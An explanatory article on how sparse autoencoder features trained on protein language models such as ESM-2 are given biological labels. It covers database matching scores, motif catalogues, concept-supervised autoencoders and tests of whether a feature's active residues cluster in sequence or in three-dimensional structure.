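# How sparse autoencoder features in protein language models are labelled

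## Why can a protein feature not be read from its sequences?

A protein language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein's sequence. To study what the model has learned, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which expresses the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. After training, each feature has a number, such as f/1503, but no name. Labelling a feature means finding out which biological pattern, if any, activates it, such as an active site, a fold or a family of enzymes. A good label helps explain what the model relies on to make predictions. A feature that activates consistently but matches no known pattern may also point to undescribed biology.

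### Proteins and the model trained on them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long. Biologists write each of the twenty standard amino acids as a letter (G for glycine, L for leucine, C for cysteine) and call each amino acid in a chain a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape. Sequence determines structure, as *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* states, and structure governs a protein's stability, interactions and activity. Some parts of the shape recur so often that they have names. A helix is a stretch coiled like a spring, and a strand is a nearly straight stretch that lies alongside others to form a sheet. A domain is a larger part of the chain that folds as a unit. A motif is a short conserved pattern, often found where the protein binds something or carries out a reaction.

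A protein family is a group of proteins that descend from a common ancestor and have similar sequences or similar shapes. Their genes change along each line of descent, but mutations that destroy the fold or the active site tend to die out, so the residues that matter most stay the same across the family while the others change.

The first protein language model dates from 2018 and was the work of Tristan Bepler and Bonnie Berger, according to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* (2025). Most of the research on features uses a later one, ESM-2, which Lin, Akin and colleagues (2022) at Meta AI presented in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model*. ESM-2 is a family of models with between 8 million and 15 billion parameters. Training hides a random subset of residues, about 15%, and the model has to predict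 them from what remains visible. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{M}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p(x_i \mid x_{/M})$$

where $x$ is a sequence, $M$ the set of hidden positions and $x_{/M}$ the sequence with those positions blanked out. If the hidden residue is glycine and the model gives glycine a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss. At 0.05, which is blind guessing among twenty letters, it adds 3.0.

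The training sequences come from UniRef50, which groups similar proteins into clusters. According to *DTI-LM*, every member of a cluster shares at least 50% of its residues with the cluster's longest sequence and overlaps at least 80% of it. Sampling evenly across about 43 million clusters exposes the model to roughly 65 million distinct sequences. The model receives no information about the proteins' structures, functions or family names. Lin and colleagues nevertheless found that, as the models grew, they contained enough information to predict a protein's structure at the level of individual atoms.

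### From 320 numbers to 10,240 features

ESM-2 represents each residue as a vector of numbers at every layer. The smallest model, ESM-2-8M, has six layers and uses 320 numbers per residue at each one. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it tends to respond to several unrelated patterns. Sparse dictionary learning is a remedy for this, and *PairSAE* (2026) traces it to work by Olshausen and Field in 1997.

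Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on all six layers of ESM-2-8M, with a dictionary 32 times as wide as the vector it replaces. For a residue with vector $x$, the encoder computes 10,240 activations and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ has 10,240 rows and 320 columns, $W_{\text{dec}}$ has the reverse, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Training minimises

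$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j(x)|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total amount of activation, which pushes most features to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two, and Simon and Zou tried values from 0.07 to 0.2. When they replaced the original vectors in ESM-2 with the reconstructed ones, the model kept at least 98.4% of its predictive performance at every layer, on a scale where a vector of zeros counts as 0%. They then rescaled each feature so that its highest activation over 50,000 proteins was 1.

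A second design drops the penalty and fixes the number of active features directly. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used it on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone. In one set-up, the dictionary had 4,096 features, of which at most 64 could be active at any residue. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a larger dictionary for a newer model, ESMC, which represents each residue with 2,560 numbers. That dictionary has 16,384 features, again with 64 active. TopK reconstructs better at a given sparsity, but Adams and colleagues note a possible drawback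 called feature absorption, in which a specific feature sometimes fires in place of a more general one that should have fired. This makes the general feature harder to label, because it is inactive in some of the cases it should cover.

The SAE's output is a large table, mostly zeros, with a row for each residue and a column for each feature. A protein of 300 residues becomes 300 rows by 10,240 columns. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), who trained their own SAEs on ESM-2-8M for *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, found that a feature is active on about 1% of the residues in a given protein, which would be three residues here. Neither loss function has a biological term, and the order of the columns is arbitrary, so someone has to work out afterwards what each column responds to.

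### How a feature of text gets its name

A standard way to label a feature in a model of ordinary language is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. At first, people looked for the pattern themselves. In 2023, OpenAI's neuron-explainer project used a language model instead. *SAE-RNA* (2025) lists that project among the precursors of the work on biological sequences. The project also tested the explanations. It gave a language model only the proposed explanation, had it predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each word of a text, and scored how well the predictions tracked the real activations. A label that doesn't predict activations on new text is a poor one, even if it fits the passages it was based on.

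The collecting and naming steps have hardly changed since. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) applied them to 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small language model. They processed 1.7 million sentences, kept the 16 contexts where each feature fired most strongly, marked the word it fired on, and asked GPT5-mini for a short description. GPT5-mini described one feature as references to keyboard keys and shortcuts (Ctrl, Alt, Shift) and another as instructions in software manuals, especially "click".

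Some of the names are poor. The description of feature 11714 lumps together file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". But anybody who reads English can see that these items don't belong together, and can go back to the contexts to try again. The method works because the person or language model naming the feature already understands the text, and so can usually see what the contexts have in common.

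### What changes when the text is a protein

Here are two fragments of protein sequence, each twelve residues long:

```
GPPGPPGPPGPP
MALWMRLLPLLA
```

The first sequence is the kind found in collagen, and even an untrained reader can see that every third letter is a G, for glycine. Simon and Zou found three features, f/4616, f/4970 and f/10003, that fire on the glycines in such repeats. Increasing the features' activation shifts the model's predictions in step with the repeat. A reader could give these features a rough name from the letters alone, but the letters don't show why the repeat exists. Three collagen chains wind around one another, and every third residue faces a crowded centre where only glycine, the smallest amino acid, fits.

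The second fragment is the beginning of insulin, as the cell first makes it. Suppose a feature fires all along it, and also along the beginning of serum albumin, a blood protein, which runs MKWVTFISLLFL. The two fragments match at only two of twelve positions: the M that begins nearly every new protein chain, and a single L. But both belong to signal peptides, short stretches at the start of a chain that send the protein out of the cell. Adams and colleagues found features of this sort in layer 28 of their model, where f/1470 and f/1555 fire across signal peptides and f/1541 fires where the cell cuts them off. A chemist would notice that both fragments are full of water-repelling residues, but this clue is not enough to identify a signal peptide, because the segments that anchor proteins in membranes are full of them too.

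The letters of a protein sequence do not mean anything to a reader in the way that a word like "click" does. Adams and colleagues call the language of proteins "more cryptic" than natural languages, which people understand intuitively. Biologists have never found motifs just by reading sequences. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes the experimental route, in which they first locate regions known to share a function and then align them to see which residues recur. This work is slow, and by 2025 ELM, a leading database of short motifs, held only about 350. With an SAE feature, the regions are already known because the feature fires there, and the function has to be found.

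A feature is also harder to read from its sequences because residues far apart in the sequence can be close together in the folded protein. In chymotrypsin, a digestive enzyme, the three residues that do the cutting are at positions 57, 102 and 195. They are 45 and 93 letters apart in the sequence, but they touch in the folded enzyme. ESM-2's vector for any residue can depend on the whole sequence, in both directions, so a feature that fires at position 195 may be responding to something at position 57. Printing the twenty letters around the firing residue, as one would print the sentence around a word, would then leave out the cause. There is evidence that models of this kind do link residues across such gaps. Their attention weights govern how much each position draws on every other. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, reports that up to 63% of the high-confidence weights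 connected residues that are close in three dimensions, against 1.3% expected by chance. The review adds that such weights are correlations and don't prove that the model uses structure to make its predictions.

The same letter in a protein sequence can stand for an amino acid with different roles in different places. Glycine sits at the crowded centre of collagen, but elsewhere it lets a loop bend. Cysteine may pair with another cysteine to pin two parts of a chain together, hold a zinc atom, or take part in a reaction. The features follow these differences closely. Some of Simon and Zou's features, such as f/6581, fire on glycine almost wherever it occurs, while the three collagen features fire on glycine in periodic repeats. Highlighted G's from a few collagens would look much the same for both kinds. Adams and colleagues expected something like one general feature for helices but found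 several that depended on context. One might fire at the beginning of a helix, another only when the helix is buried inside the protein, and another only when it reaches a certain length. They also found features for particular amino acids in particular surroundings, such as asparagine in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. The meaning of an English word also depends on context, but a reader can see that context in the sentence, whereas a reader can't see from a protein sequence which parts are buried.

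The last difficulty lies in the examples themselves, so it would remain even for a reader who could see all of this. The sixteen passages containing "click" were written by different people about different programs, and they differ in nearly everything else, so the common word stands out. The proteins at the top of a feature's list are often relatives, which have almost everything in common. Adams and colleagues show a feature that fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes with which bacteria destroy penicillin. All its strongest examples have that helix, but they also share the same overall fold, chemistry and active-site residues, as well as long runs of similar sequence. The labels "central helix", "beta-lactamase", "penicillin-destroying enzyme" and "this particular run of residues" fit these examples equally well, and adding ten more beta-lactamases would not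 help a reader choose between them.

Only proteins with some of the family's shared properties but not others can show which ones the feature depends on. Adams and colleagues looked at proteins outside the family that have a similar structure, and the feature fired only marginally on them. That rules out the label "helix of this shape", but it leaves open which of the shared properties matter. If every known protein with one of these properties also has the others, no natural example will settle the question.

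Features that respond mainly to one protein family are common. A large subset of the features that Adams and colleagues examined fire strongly on one family and weakly on most other proteins. *RumiFold* (2026) trained SAEs on a different model and found that most of the labelled features respond to a protein family or domain and fire on only a few residues of each member. The training task gives a reason to expect such features, because once a model has placed a sequence in its family, it can predict many of the hidden residues from what the relatives have at the same positions. Earlier research, cited by Simon and Zou and by Adams and colleagues, suggests that protein models mostly store such evolutionary patterns and have not learned the physics of folding.

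Careful sampling helps only partly. Setlur and colleagues grouped their proteins at 30% sequence identity and took at most one from each group, so that a large family of near-copies could not fill the sample. But relatives with less than 30% identity can still share a fold and an active site, and if a feature fires on only one family, the proteins left in its sample are all still related.

### Where the meaning comes from instead

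The letters in a protein sequence don't show what a feature means, so researchers need other information to interpret it. Specialists still interpret some features one at a time. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* relied on manual analysis by experts and says future methods should rely on it less. For thousands of features, researchers have three substitutes for this analysis: database annotations, three-dimensional structures, and descriptions written by language models.

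An annotation is a statement about a protein or a stretch of it. The usual source is Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. Simon and Zou list the fields they drew on, among them these:

| Swiss-Prot entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Active site | Residues directly involved in the protein's chemical reaction |
| Binding site | Places where the protein interacts with another molecule |
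| Disulfide bond | Bonds between sulfur atoms that stabilise the structure |
| Helix, strand, turn | The local shape of the chain |
| Signal or transit peptide | Stretches that direct the protein out of the cell or into one of its compartments |
| Domain, motif, zinc finger | Larger units and short conserved patterns with a known role |
| Function, catalytic activity, family | Statements about the protein as a whole |

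Every row except the last refers to specific positions, which can be compared with the positions where a feature fires. For example, the entry for insulin marks its signal peptide. If a feature fires there and on other marked signal peptides, "signal peptide" is a candidate label for it. No one could have found that label by comparing the letters of the sequences. InterPro, the other database in regular use, combines annotations from many sources, including Pfam for domains and CATH/Gene3D for a hierarchy of structures. It is the natural place to look up which family a protein belongs to.

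A protein's structure shows how its residues are arranged in space, which is hard to see from the sequence. The AlphaFold database holds three-dimensional models of proteins that the AlphaFold system has predicted from their sequences, with a confidence score for each residue. A researcher can colour the residues where a feature fires and see whether they touch, sit on the surface or line a pocket. The models are predictions, not experimental measurements, but the median confidence was 91.35 out of 100 for the Swiss-Prot proteins that Setlur and colleagues used. Structure can also help when a feature matches no existing annotation. Simon and Zou's f/8386 fires on a coil called a hexapeptide beta helix, which occurs in proteins with quite different functions and has no Swiss-Prot annotation of its own. However, a structure doesn't include a description of what the protein does.

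Having a language model describe the features is the closest method to the one used for text. In the study that MIT reported, Claude compared the features' activity with known properties of the proteins, such as their family or location in the cell, and then wrote in plain English what each feature appeared to respond to. Like a human reader, though, the model writing the description relies mostly on what people have already recorded. Simon and Zou gave their model the proteins' Swiss-Prot records along with the activations. Setlur and colleagues object that such descriptions depend on the existing literature about the proteins and may not make full use of structural information, which is a particular handicap for proteins that nobody has studied.

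## How are features matched to database annotations?

A program can look for a feature's label in Swiss-Prot by measuring how well the residues where the feature fires overlap with the residues an annotation marks. Simon and Zou designed such a procedure for InterPLM. A person first chooses the concepts, which are the annotation categories that can serve as labels, and the program does the rest by counting.

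### Scoring a feature against a concept

Simon and Zou drew 50,000 proteins at random from Swiss-Prot, all shorter than 1,024 residues, and split them into two halves of 25,000. For each kind of annotation, they marked whether it applied to each residue, such as whether the residue was inside a zinc finger or part of an active site. They kept a concept only if the first half contained more than ten separate examples of it or more than 1,500 residues, which left 433 concepts. This cutoff excludes labels for small families. For example, an enzyme family with eight members in the first half, each with one 150-residue domain, has only eight examples and 1,200 residues, so it misses both thresholds.

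Annotations are yes or no, but activations run from 0 to 1, so comparing them requires a cut-off above which a feature counts as "on". Simon and Zou tried five cut-offs (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and kept the best-scoring one for each pair of feature and concept. With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five cut-offs, this makes about 22 million comparisons for each layer of the model.

The score is a version of F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Precision is the fraction of residues activating the feature that have the annotation. Recall is normally the fraction of annotated residues that activate the feature.

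Ordinary recall works badly when the annotation covers a large domain and the feature responds to a small part of it. Feature f/7653 fires on two conserved positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, which are enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The test half contained 45 of these enzymes. The feature hit both positions in every one and had a precision of 1. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so two hits give a recall of only 0.011:

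$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.011}{1 + 0.011} \approx 0.02$$

By this measure, f/7653 has almost nothing to do with tyrosine recombinases, although it identifies them perfectly. Simon and Zou therefore kept precision as it was and counted recall by domain:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{annotated residues where the feature fires}}{\text{all residues where the feature fires}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one hit}}{\text{all domains}}$$

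Recall for f/7653 is now 45 out of 45, and its F1 rises from 0.02 to 1.

A feature and an annotation count as a match if their F1 is above 0.5 in the first half of the proteins and again in the second. The second test removes pairs that scored well only by chance among the many features and cut-offs tried. It is a weaker test of whether a label extends to new proteins, because the split was random and proteins from the same family can be in both halves.

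### What the score leaves out

A made-up domain of 180 residues illustrates a drawback of the domain rule. The feature in the first row below behaves like f/7653, and the others are hypothetical.

| Where the feature fires | Ordinary F1 | Domain-adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two residues in every domain | 0.02 | 1 |
| One residue in every domain | 0.01 | 1 |
| All 180 residues in every domain | 1 | 1 |
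| All 180 residues in every domain, and twice as many residues elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 180 residues, but in only a third of the domains | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A feature that fires on a single catalytic residue and a feature that fires across the whole domain get the same score and the same label, though they may have very different roles in the model. A feature that fired on a different residue in every domain would also score 1, because the score doesn't require a feature to fire at the same position each time. Telling these cases apart requires looking at where each feature fires.

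The last two rows show that a pass mark of 0.5 is lenient. If a feature fires somewhere in every domain of a certain type, its recall is 1, and it passes if its precision exceeds one third. Almost two thirds of the residues where it fires can then lie outside the domains it is named after.

The choice of cut-off can make a label even narrower. Suppose a feature reaches 0.9 on kinases, the enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and 0.3 on many unrelated proteins that, like kinases, bind the fuel molecule ATP. At a cut-off of 0, the label "kinase" has poor precision. At 0.8, only the kinases remain, so precision is 1 and the procedure records that score. The label then describes only the feature's strongest activations, even though the weaker ones also contribute to the SAE's reconstruction of the model's vector.

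Three of Simon and Zou's features have the same label, "TonB-dependent receptor beta barrel". A beta barrel is a sheet of strands rolled into a tube, and TonB-dependent receptors are barrels in the outer membrane of some bacteria that take in iron and other scarce nutrients. The label fits f/1503 almost exactly, with an F1 of 0.998. The other two features scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they also fire on other beta barrels. Simon and Zou report that their recall is high. If it were exactly 1, their precision would be about 0.66 and 0.44, so more than half of the residues where the lower-scoring feature fires would be outside TonB-dependent receptor barrels. "Beta barrel" would be a better label for that feature, but the only sign of this in the match is its F1 of 0.611.

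A label can also be too broad. Simon and Zou found a cluster of features that activate in the binding site of kinases. One responds to a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, where the reaction takes place, while two others respond to separate regions near the loop. Matching these features to a concept that covers the whole site gives all three the same label. Their differences appear only when someone plots their activations on one protein, as Simon and Zou did with protein kinase A.

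### How many features get a label

In the 2024 preprint, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched at least one concept, and the matches covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts, or about 18 features per matched concept. For comparison, Simon and Zou applied the same procedure to the model's neurons, the 320 numbers in its own vector. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched a concept, and they covered 15 concepts.

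The raw counts exaggerate the SAE's advantage because it has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. At best, 25% of features matched a concept, compared with 14% of neurons. The difference in the number of concepts matched is more impressive, at 143 for features and 15 for neurons. A larger dictionary has more chances to match any given concept, but size alone can't explain the difference, since an equally large dictionary trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights matched none of the biological concepts.

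The preprint also reports that "less than 20%" of features across layers have a Swiss-Prot label, which seems to contradict the 25%. Most likely, 2,548 is the count for the best of the six layers, while the 20% refers to all six together. The figures would then be compatible, with fewer than 12,288 of the 61,440 features labelled overall and the other five layers averaging fewer than about 1,950 each. The counting method may also explain some of the difference, because the preprint's methods describe counting matching pairs, so that a feature with two concepts would appear twice, while its figure caption describes counting features.

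The 2025 *Nature Methods* version reports slightly fewer features. *From conservation scores to language models* cites it as reporting 2,309 features, or 23% of a layer, and the same counts of 46 neurons and 143 concepts.

All these counts come from SAEs that Simon and Zou selected for their agreement with Swiss-Prot. For each layer, they trained twenty SAEs with different settings, scored each against 135 concepts on part of the first half, and kept the one whose best features had the highest average F1. This is sensible if the aim is to find features that people can name, but a typical SAE of the twenty would probably have had fewer matches.

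Even in the best layer, about three quarters of the features have no label, though some of these are easy to interpret by other means. When Simon and Zou grouped features by the similarity of their decoder vectors, the features in one group matched no Swiss-Prot concept but consistently fired on glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. The concept list had no entry that fitted these features.

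### Adding more databases

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) used a longer list of annotations in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, matching 10,240 features against more than 20 sources, including hierarchical codes.

CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by shape and ancestry, shows why a hierarchy is useful. A code that begins with 2 means that a domain consists mostly of strands, 2.40 means that the strands form a barrel, and 2.40.170.20 is the barrel of the TonB-dependent receptors. Suppose a feature fires on all the barrel residues in the database and no others, and a quarter of those residues belong to these receptors. Against the receptor code, its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.4 and it gets no label. Against 2.40, its F1 is 1. Testing a feature at each level of the hierarchy can therefore find the level at which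 it is specific, which is impossible with a flat list that has an entry only for the receptors.

Labels can still be too broad with a longer list of concepts. Silberg and colleagues report that some features pick out patterns more specific than any category in the existing databases, and they propose using such features to identify parts of domains that have no entry of their own. Adding databases can also give a feature several labels with the same meaning, because more than one database may have an entry for the same domain. Each added concept makes a coincidental match more likely.

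### When the catalogue is short

ELM contains about 350 short motifs, including sites where proteins bind a partner, are chemically modified or are cut. These are the patterns one would expect a feature to capture most neatly.

Chao Hou, Di Liu and Yufeng Shen used ELM to evaluate their SAE, MotifAE, in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. They trained it on the last layer of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, with 40,960 features. They added a loss term that penalizes a feature for firing on isolated residues, by requiring at least one residue within a window of three to have activations similar to those of the current residue. Motifs are usually short runs of neighbouring residues, so the term builds this biological knowledge into the training without using information about any particular motif.

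The comparison covered 270 motifs and left out those with fewer than 20 experimentally verified residues, since one of 40,960 features could easily match such a small target by luck. Each feature was scored by AUROC, the probability that it is more active on a randomly chosen residue inside the motif than on one outside it, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, and no cut-off is needed. The best feature for each motif had a median AUROC of 0.88, against 0.80 for a standard SAE trained without the extra term. Luck raises both figures because each uses the best of a very large number of features, so the gap between them is better evidence than either figure alone.

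The gap also depends on what AUROC measures. Suppose a feature fires on one particular residue of a ten-residue motif and nowhere else. The other nine residues tie with everything outside the motif, so the AUROC is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely above chance. Simon and Zou's score for the same feature would be 1. AUROC favours features that fire across the whole motif, which MotifAE's extra term encourages. Part of its lead over the standard SAE may therefore come from covering more of each motif rather than from identifying motifs better.

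Some of the matches are convincing. Feature f/13268 separates one phosphorylation motif from its surroundings with an AUROC of 0.97 across 12 proteins, and its activation peaks on the tyrosine that receives the phosphate. In other cases, a high score can suggest the wrong name. Feature f/27416 matched 17 different motifs with an AUROC above 0.9, so a label based only on its best match would name a single motif. All 17 are at the very end of the protein chain, and the feature had no predictive value for motifs elsewhere. It fires in 96% of the proteins with a known motif at the end of the chain but in only 39% of proteins chosen at random, so it doesn't simply mark the end of the chain. The best label is something like "functional chain ending", but ELM has no such entry.

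At that level, 146 features matched a motif, but 6,421 features fired coherently on stretches of 5 to 30 residues, the length that Hou and colleagues take as a sign of a possible motif. Most of these features therefore have no counterpart in ELM. Some may correspond to undescribed motifs and others to patterns with no function, but ELM lists too few motifs to distinguish them.

Hou and colleagues describe such features by their sequences instead. They collect the stretches where a feature fires, align them, and calculate how often each amino acid occurs at each of five core positions. Two features had the pattern RRHRR, for example, and two others had LPLP. The features that were best at finding a known motif also tended to have patterns that agreed with ELM's definition of it, so the method does recover real motifs. But it gives only a sequence pattern, and the function of a pattern such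 as RRHRR has to be determined another way.

Laboratory measurements can fill part of this gap. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make many variants of a protein, each with an altered residue, and measure how well each variant works. The average damage from changes at a position shows how much that residue matters. Across 177 such data sets, the activation of the best MotifAE feature had a median rank correlation of 0.41 with residue importance, compared with 0.33 for the standard SAE. The correlation was 0.52 where the experiment measured a protein's activity and 0.38 where it measured stability.

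Hou and colleagues also used stability measurements to select features. Using experiments on 412 domains, they found a set of 1,404 features that best predicted how mutations affect stability when used alone to rebuild the model's vectors. On domains with less than 30% sequence identity to those used for the selection, the median correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the unmodified ESM-2 over the whole data set. This gives the set a meaningful label, "related to stability", without database annotations, but the label gives little information about what any single feature responds to.

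### Labels for whole proteins

Many annotations describe a whole protein rather than specific positions in it. Examples include terms such as "sodium ion transport" from the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, which processes they take part in and where in the cell they are found. To compare a feature with such a term, researchers reduce its activations to a single number per protein, for instance the maximum, and check whether that number is higher for proteins with the term. Alternatively, they can train the SAE on one vector per protein. In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) extracted features from both protein-level and residue-level vectors.

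A match to a GO term shows which proteins a feature activates on, but not what it responds to within them. If every sodium transporter in the sample has a certain type of membrane-spanning helix, a feature for that helix can match "sodium ion transport" perfectly. Residue-level concepts are less prone to this mistake, because a helix feature also activates on residues outside the sodium-binding site, which lowers its precision. Protein family labels have the same limitation, and Adams and colleagues score features for family specificity separately.

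F1 scores for whole proteins also depend heavily on how common the annotation is in the test set, so scores from balanced sets can't be compared directly with scores from databases where the annotation is rare. In *ProtSAE* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Lei and colleagues tested features on 15 GO terms, using 5,000 proteins that have the term and 5,000 that don't. In this balanced set, a feature that fires on every protein has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. It would pass Simon and Zou's threshold of 0.5 without distinguishing between the two groups. A feature that fires on 90% of the proteins with a term and 10% of those without has an F1 of 0.9 in the balanced set. In a database where 1% of proteins have the term, its F1 is about 0.15 because most of its hits are false.

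### Building the concepts into the training

All the methods so far train the SAE first and use annotations only afterwards. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary SAE features often mix several concepts, so no annotation fits them well. Their SAE, ProtSAE, reserves some features for concepts chosen in advance. They call these features "defined" and the rest "unknown". Their main experiments used the largest ESM-2 model and annotations from 77,647 Swiss-Prot proteins with GO terms.

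For each chosen concept, ProtSAE computes a probability that the concept is present, given the model's vector $x$:

$$\pi = \sigma\big(W_{\text{pred}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{pred}}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. Training adjusts $W_{\text{pred}}$ until the probabilities agree with the annotations. Each defined feature then uses the same direction as its predictor, and only its scale can change to improve the reconstruction. If a concept's probability is above 0.5, ProtSAE also raises the activation of its defined feature to at least the average of the unknown features. Liu and colleagues added this step because the SAE otherwise tended to rebuild $x$ mostly from the unknown features.

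The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{annot}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{annot}} + \lambda_{\text{axiom}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{axiom}}$$

The first part of the loss is the usual reconstruction error, the second penalizes disagreement with the annotations, and the third penalizes violations of the logical relations among GO terms. For example, zinc ion binding is a kind of metal ion binding, so a protein with the narrower term should also have the broader one. Liu and colleagues set both constants to 1.

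ProtSAE predicted GO terms much better than SAEs trained without annotations. Its best F-score over all cut-offs, averaged over three data sets, was 0.579, against 0.444 for a standard TopK SAE. This is expected, since ProtSAE learned from annotations while building its features. A fairer comparison is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same kind of annotations directly from the model's vectors, without an SAE. The probe had a lower F-score than ProtSAE, 0.537, but a larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.522 against 0.487. The formula for $\pi$ is that of a linear probe, so a defined feature is close to being a probe inside an SAE.

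This changes what the label means. An ordinary SAE learns its features without annotations, so a feature that matches "zinc finger" is some evidence that the pattern is a natural unit in the model. A defined feature matches its concept because the loss trained it to. Its success shows that the information is present in the model's vectors and easy to read out, but not that the model's computation is organized around that concept. An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the two can differ. When they let the reconstruction error also adjust the directions of the defined features, reconstruction improved slightly, but the ability to predict the concepts fell sharply. They conclude that reconstruction brings mixed meanings into the features. Another possible explanation is that the directions most useful for reconstructing the model's vectors are not the ones that correspond to GO terms.

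Even when the concept is chosen in advance, the feature matched to it may respond to something that occurs alongside it. On one bacterial protein, Liu and colleagues' feature for "iron ion binding" fires strongly in regions that belong to the TonB-dependent receptor structure. These receptors take in iron, but a feature for the receptor's shape would look the same on this protein, and a GO term for the whole protein can't separate the two. For four metals, including zinc and manganese, they had annotations of the binding residues, and they show features that highlight the binding sites.

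Because ProtSAE's concepts are chosen in advance, its defined features cannot reveal new ones. Simon and Zou's f/8386, a coil feature without a Swiss-Prot entry, could only have appeared among ProtSAE's unknown features, which need labelling afterwards like those of any other SAE. Detail below the level of the concept may also be lost, since ProtSAE gives each concept one defined feature, whereas the ordinary SAE had separate features for different parts of the kinase binding site. Finally, if a protein has a function that nobody has recorded, the missing annotation counts as a negative label in the loss. Training then pushes the feature to stay inactive on the proteins where its activity would be most informative.

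## What does three-dimensional structure add to a label?

Database matching can only find labels that biologists have already written down. A protein's structure adds evidence by showing where the residues that activate a feature sit in the folded protein, whether or not anyone has named the pattern they form.

### Colouring a structure by activation

A structure file gives the position in space of each residue's atoms. A feature has one activation per residue, so a viewing program can colour each residue according to its activation. AlphaFold's models are convenient for this because they cover nearly all of Swiss-Prot and use the same residue numbering as the sequence. Experimental structures often lack the flexible parts of the chain, and a researcher may first have to match the residues in the file to the letters of the sequence.

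Simon and Zou show each feature on the protein where it activates most strongly, first along the sequence, with taller letters for higher activation, and then on the folded structure, with darker pink for higher activation.

Leucine-rich repeats are a good example of a pattern that is hard to see in the sequence view. Each repeat is 20 to 30 residues long, with leucines at the same positions, and a protein may have a dozen repeats in a row. If a feature fires on one leucine in each repeat, the sequence view shows isolated peaks more than twenty residues apart. In the folded protein, the repeats stack against one another, and those leucines form a row inside the stack. Simon and Zou's feature f/3147 fires on leucines and cysteines in such repeats, according to Claude's description of it. They use it as one of their examples of features that activate on residues close in sequence, close in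 space, or both.

Colouring one protein by several features can also distinguish features with similar top proteins. The glycosyltransferase features f/2244 and f/9047 fire strongly on each other's best example. In AmsK, a bacterial glycosyltransferase, they fire on neighbouring but different regions.

A picture of one protein is weak evidence for a label. It usually shows the protein with the highest activation, and people easily see patterns in a handful of coloured residues. Checking that a pattern is real requires measurements on many proteins.

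### Close in sequence or close in space?

Simon and Zou devised a test of whether a feature's active residues cluster along the chain or in the folded protein. Distances in proteins are usually given in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and neighbouring residues in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart.

For each feature, they sampled 100 proteins that had an AlphaFold structure and an activation above 0.6, and they excluded features with fewer than 25 such proteins. In each protein, they found the residue with the highest activation and calculated two averages around it:

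- the mean activation within two positions of it in the sequence
- the mean activation of the residues within 6 Å of it in space

They then shuffled the activations within the protein five times and averaged the results to estimate what chance would produce. A paired t-test across the proteins shows whether the real averages are consistently higher than the shuffled ones. Cohen's d, the average difference divided by a standard deviation, measures the size of the gap.

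A hypothetical protein of 300 residues illustrates the two averages. Eight other residues lie within 6 Å of the peak, and every average excludes the peak itself.

| Where else the feature fires, at 0.9 | Sequence average | Space average | Shuffled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residues far away in the chain but within 6 Å | 0 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Two residues on either side of the peak, in a helix | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
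| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature in the second row responds to a short run of letters, but it also passes the structural test, because neighbours in the chain are also neighbours in space. A significant structural result is therefore not enough to call a feature structural. For features whose structural result remains significant after correction for the number of tests, Simon and Zou divide the structural effect size, d, by the sequential one to see which kind of clustering dominates.

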